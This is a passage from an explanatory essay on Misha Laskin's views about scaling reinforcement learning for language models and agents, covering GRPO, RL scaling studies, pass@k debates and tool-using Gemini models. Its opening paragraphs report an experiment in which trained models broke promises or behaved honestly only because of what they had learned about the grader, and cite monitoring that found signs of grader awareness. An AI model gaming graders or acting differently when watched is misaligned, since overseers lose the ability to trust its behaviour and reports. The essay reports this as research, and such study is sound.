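The evidence comes from one RL run and mostly from short programming tasks, and training on the documents may have changed the models in other ways. The experiment also doesn't test Laskin's claim directly, because o3's graders were not ground truth. But the experiment shows why success in training may not be enough. AlphaGo only played Go, where the rule used to train it is also the measure of whether it played well. People use language models in situations where nothing grades them, and Højmark and colleagues argue that a model could go wrong there even if its grader had been perfect.

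In 2024, Laskin told Sequoia Capital that "safety is reliability." He considered an agent unsafe if it breaks things on someone's computer, and safe if it does what people intended and asked for. By that definition, breaking the promise was a safety failure. But reliability is hard to measure. Counting completed tasks makes the copy that broke its promise 87% of the time look more reliable. Measuring honesty can also mislead, because the other copy looks safe even though its honesty depended on what it had learned about the grader.

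Laskin also praised research that looks inside models, such as work searching for neurons associated with lying. Such methods may detect what behavior alone does not reveal. Højmark and colleagues cite a result from Anthropic, which monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 during RL. Anthropic found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

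## Scaling reinforcement learning beyond chat, 2024 to 2026

Despite the trouble with reward models, Laskin's work on Gemini left him wanting to do more RL. He told Manifold that after Gemini 1.5 launched in early 2024, he thought the ingredients were finally available. He saw nothing fundamentally wrong with RL and thought language models supplied the generality it had lacked. Developers still had to find suitable tasks and a reliable reward.

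He also doubted how much further pre-training alone could go. The internet is a fixed and noisy body of text, so he expected ever larger models to extract less and less from it. He said several laboratories had started to see diminishing returns. He thought better data and architectures would still bring progress, but he could not see how they would lead to systems that work autonomously or discover anything new.

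Short context windows had meanwhile stopped being an obstacle. Laskin's Algorithm Distillation paper had named them as its main limitation. He told Sequoia Capital that he had expected longer ones to need a research breakthrough, but scale was enough. Gemini 1.5 Pro accepts 2 million tokens, according to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the technical report on a later generation of models.

Laskin thought language models still lacked depth. They could attempt almost anything but could not reliably finish a long task, whereas AlphaGo had great depth in a single game. Laskin and Antonoglou could have worked on this at DeepMind, but they thought they would move faster on their own, and Laskin said the large companies treated the problem as one of their "side quests". He was pitching his own company, however, and Google had begun its work on reasoning models before he left. It later put much more computing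 power into RL.

### What agents need before RL can help

Laskin defines an agent as an AI system that reasons on its own and takes as many steps as it needs to reach a goal. Long tasks are hard for agents because errors accumulate. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, errors are independent, and a single wrong step ruins the task, it completes a 20-step task with probability 0.95^20, or 36%. To succeed 90% of the time, it would have to get about 99.5% of its steps right. An agent that corrects its mistakes will do better, and Laskin later pointed out that reasoning models had begun to do this.

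Laskin argued that reinforcement learning could make agents more reliable, given a model that sometimes succeeds, a supply of tasks, an environment in which to attempt them, and a way to check the results at scale.

His example of a model that sometimes succeeds was a coding agent that solved about 13% of its tasks. If an agent has a 13% chance of solving a task and the training algorithm samples 16 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.87^16, or 89%. If the agent has only a 0.1% chance of solving the task, that chance falls to 1 − 0.999^16, or 1.6%, and nearly all the computing power used on the task is wasted.

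The waste follows from how GRPO, the algorithm behind the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek R1, scores each attempt against the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If 2 of the 16 attempts earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, each success has an advantage of about +2.6 and each failure about −0.4. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the hardest problems therefore contribute nothing to training, even though the model has the most to learn from them.

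A group in which every attempt succeeds contributes nothing either. In *Lecture 5*, part of a course on post-training, Lambert lists seven projects that tested their tasks in advance and kept those the model solved roughly 20% to 80% of the time. By that standard, a 13% chance is a little low but workable. But Laskin's 13% was an average over many tasks. An agent that always solves 13% of them and never solves the rest would have the same average but learn nothing from RL, however many attempts it made.

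Laskin expected the tasks to come from products that people use. Environments took more work, because every customer gives an agent different tools, and training on one set risks overfitting to it. One solution is to build copies of real software. Laskin presented Reflection's code comprehension agent in *Asimov* (2025), a July episode of the podcast No Priors that also covered training in such copies.

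Laskin called verification "perhaps the biggest challenge" in the 2024 interview. Programs can check answers in mathematics and textbook coding, so developers trained models on those and hoped that the skill would generalize. Laskin thought this did not address the problem directly. *OMEGA* (2025), a study of mathematical reasoning, lends his view some support. RL greatly improved the skills that models practiced, often to more than 69% accuracy, but models that had mastered two skills separately almost always failed when a problem required both. On most problems that needed a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero. But Lambert cites two developers who found that RL on text reasoning also improved their models' results on vision tasks.

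### Does RL ever stop improving a model?

On Manifold in March 2025, Stephen Hsu observed that a performance curve in the DeepSeek R1 paper seemed to be flattening and asked whether more RL would still help. Laskin answered that RL curves tend to be log-linear, so each tenfold increase in computing power adds about the same improvement. With a good way to check its output and reasonable exploration, he said, the model "basically never stops learning". He conceded that RL algorithms do stop improving in practice, but thought developers can usually find a way past the plateau.

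Seven months later, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, published what they describe as the first large systematic study of the question. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on training a model with 8 billion parameters to solve mathematics problems, and measured its success rate on 1,000 problems that they had held back. An S-shaped curve fitted the results:

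R_C − R_0 = (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R_0 is the success rate at the start, and R_C is the rate after compute C. A is the ceiling the curve approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

If B = 2, close to the value they fitted for their best method in one comparison, the model has made 10% of its total gain at a third of C_mid, 50% at C_mid, and 90% at three times C_mid. Each tripling of compute in this range adds 40 percentage points, as a log-linear rule predicts, so someone who saw only this part of the curve could easily conclude that it was log-linear. But the next tripling adds only 9 points, and the one after that about 1.

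In their longest run on the 8-billion-parameter model, the researchers fitted the S-shaped curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and its extrapolation closely matched the model's progress up to 100,000.

Laskin's remark about getting past plateaus is better supported, because the ceiling depended on the method. Calculating the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%, because the software that generates answers and the software that trains on them had been computing slightly different probabilities. Longer reasoning also raised the ceiling, although it slowed early progress. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and surpassed the smaller one's performance with a sixth of its RL compute.

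Khatri and colleagues kept the model and the training problems fixed within each run and went through the problems several times. AlphaGo played against itself, so its opponent improved as it did. A language model with a growing supply of harder tasks might likewise continue to improve for longer than these curves suggest. Khatri and colleagues also left RL for agents to future work, so their study doesn't test the kind of training that Laskin most wanted to scale.

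### New abilities or better odds?

Hsu suggested that RL only makes a pre-trained model behave more usefully, without making it stronger. Laskin agreed about breadth, but thought that in mathematics, coding and other areas with checkable answers, RL first reinforces good reasoning already in the model and then goes beyond it. When the policy happens to find a strategy that works, RL makes it more likely to use that strategy again. He said that reasoning models had already learned things that their pre-trained versions had not.

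A month later, Yue, Chen and colleagues disputed this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). They compared models before and after RL using pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If RL teaches a model to solve new problems, the trained model should stay ahead even when both versions get hundreds of attempts.

The RL-trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the original models overtook them as k grew, on mathematics, coding and visual problems. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. In a separate run, training raised pass@1 from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

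A model given hundreds of attempts may guess some answers correctly, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in a set of school mathematics questions. The original model had solved 25 of these problems, and for 24 of them, at least one attempt contained valid reasoning.

Whether RL adds new knowledge depends on what counts as new. A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256, so it usually counts as able to solve the problem under pass@256. But a user who asks once will almost always get a wrong answer. Using RL to raise the success rate to 60% makes a large practical difference, though it barely changes pass@256. Laskin's account also begins with an accidental success, which the pre-trained model must be able to produce.

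But RL could still take a model further over many rounds. Suppose a solution needs two unusual moves, and the pre-trained model makes each once in 1,000 attempts. It makes both together about once in a million. If an easier problem rewards the first move alone, RL can make that move routine, and the policy then needs only about 1,000 attempts to find the second.

The 2025 paper *ProRL* supports this more optimistic view. According to Khatri and colleagues, *ProRL* trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mix of reasoning tasks for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours. It used a KL penalty and periodic resets to keep the training stable, and reported solution strategies beyond the original model's abilities. Yue and colleagues had left open whether longer training would change their result, so the two papers do not directly contradict each other. Part of the disagreement may come from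 how long each team trained and on what.

Later experiments suggest that the results of RL depend heavily on what the model has learned beforehand. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) invented an arithmetic puzzle with scrambled number symbols to control which strategies a small model knew. Some problems were easier to work forward and others backward. They taught one version of the model only the forward strategy, another only the backward one, and a third both, then trained all three with RL on longer problems. The first two leveled off at about 60% and 50% accuracy. The third exceeded 95%, mainly because it learned which strategy suited which problem. RL also made the model better at carrying out the strategies it knew, but the researchers saw no new ones.

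Cai and colleagues found problems that a model rarely or never solved in 256 attempts, showed it a teacher's worked solutions to 20 of them, and then applied RL, repeating the process three times. Averaged over five models, pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, whereas it fell by 0.5 points after ordinary RL. The method enabled the models to solve more problems, but the teacher provided the first examples, so the gain is not evidence that RL can find new strategies by itself.

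The best evidence for Laskin's side concerns new combinations of familiar steps. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After RL, models solved puzzles with more numbers than they had trained on, and with arrangements of operations they had not seen. Lambert still lists the general question as open. Most of these studies used small models and problems with a single answer, so they are weak evidence about the much larger models that companies train.

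### From one answer to many actions

Laskin considered DeepSeek R1's training more powerful than ordinary RLHF but still a weak form of RL. He called it "single step" because the model thinks for a long time and then gives one answer, which the algorithm treats as a single action. Khatri and colleagues put the RL for R1-Zero, a version that skipped initial training on example answers, at 100,000 GPU-hours, only 3.75% of the compute for pre-training.

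He expected the next systems to think, act, look at the result and think again. This makes training harder because of credit assignment, the problem of working out which actions deserve the reward. If an agent takes 20 actions and then fails a test, the failure alone doesn't show which action caused it.

Laskin also expected a drawback, because RL "couples" a model to its environment. An agent that trains with a particular browser and code editor will master those tools but may do worse with others. AlphaStar had been tied to StarCraft in the same way. Laskin guessed that OpenAI had built its Deep Research product by training a reasoning model further on the product's own search tools, though he said he did not know.

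The Gemini 2.5 report, published four months after the interview, shows Google moving in the direction he described. Google increased the compute for RL and trained the models in more complex environments, including some that require several actions and tool use. Gemini 2.0 was Google's first model family trained to call tools such as Google Search directly. Gemini 2.5 can search, reason about what it finds and search again.

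Google names two sources of reward, verifiable rewards and "model-based generative rewards". Verifiable rewards suit tasks with a definite result. According to a summary by the conference organizer AI Engineer, Jack Rae explained in a 2025 talk that Gemini learns to think by receiving positive or negative rewards depending on whether it solves tasks correctly. This training doesn't require anyone to prescribe the steps in between.

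The second kind again relies on a model's judgment. *Gemini 2.5 Pro From 0506 to 0605*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, describes how Google prompts a model to act as a critic and grade answers, often by comparing them. It warns that a policy may learn to satisfy the critic instead of the user, the weakness Laskin had described in reward models. Google added checkable rewards but kept learned ones, as one would expect if many useful tasks cannot be checked automatically.

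Gemini's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, rose from 34.2% for 1.5 Pro to 67.2% for 2.5 Pro. But Google had also changed the architecture, added more code to the pre-training data and selected new engineering tasks for post-training, and it doesn't say how much each change contributed.

Google reports no test of whether training Gemini with tools made it worse at using unfamiliar ones, so Laskin's warning about coupling remains a prediction. One Google Cloud service does fit his idea of training for a particular environment. *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* describes how customers can train Gemini with RL on their own prompts, for uses that include agents. Customers write the reward functions, so they have to solve the verification problem themselves.

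Laskin told Manifold that data collection was even more obscure than model training, and that DeepSeek's otherwise open paper revealed almost nothing about it. Google doesn't disclose its methods of acquiring data either, according to Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, part of a project that rates AI developers.

Other developers made the same move. Lambert writes that work on agents followed very quickly after the first reasoning models, and cites DeepSeek V3.2, released in December 2025, as a model that reasons while it uses tools. Laskin was right about the direction, although by March 2025 others expected it too. Lambert leaves open whether agents need a fundamentally different training recipe.

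### The two-year forecast

Laskin did not think that language models had produced anything like AlphaGo's move 37, the move against Lee Sedol that looked like a mistake and turned out to be brilliant. He had tested a language model on his own doctoral thesis, about an effect in quantum physics. The first part of the thesis's central calculation is undergraduate physics, the second is graduate physics, and the third was his own discovery. The model got only the first two parts right, however he worded the prompt.

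He expected this to change soon. The first era of deep RL had taken more than five years to get from Atari games to its most advanced systems, but language models had far more money and infrastructure behind them. He predicted that a language model would be superintelligent in some meaningful areas of knowledge work in "a couple of years", and thought physics and mathematics might change sooner than other fields.

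AI had solved major open problems in mathematics by autumn 2026, so that part of his forecast came true within the two years. For example, OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI also published the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Because the problem was open, the models could not have copied a finished proof from the literature, whereas the model that Laskin tried got only the textbook parts of his thesis right. His broader prediction about knowledge work is too vague to score.

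Laskin expected stronger RL to bring about this change, but no one can tell from a finished proof whether it did. The ability to find one may come from pre-training, from RL, or from the computing power the system uses on the problem. To separate these, researchers would have to give the same model the same problem before and after RL, with the same number of attempts, as Yue and colleagues did with much smaller models. Their results suggest how RL might matter less than it seems. When a computer can check proofs, a system can generate a very large number and keep the one that passes, so a model that succeeds only once in many thousands of attempts may be good enough. RL would still greatly reduce the number of attempts needed if it raised that success rate, and for a hard problem that may determine whether anyone finds the proof at all.
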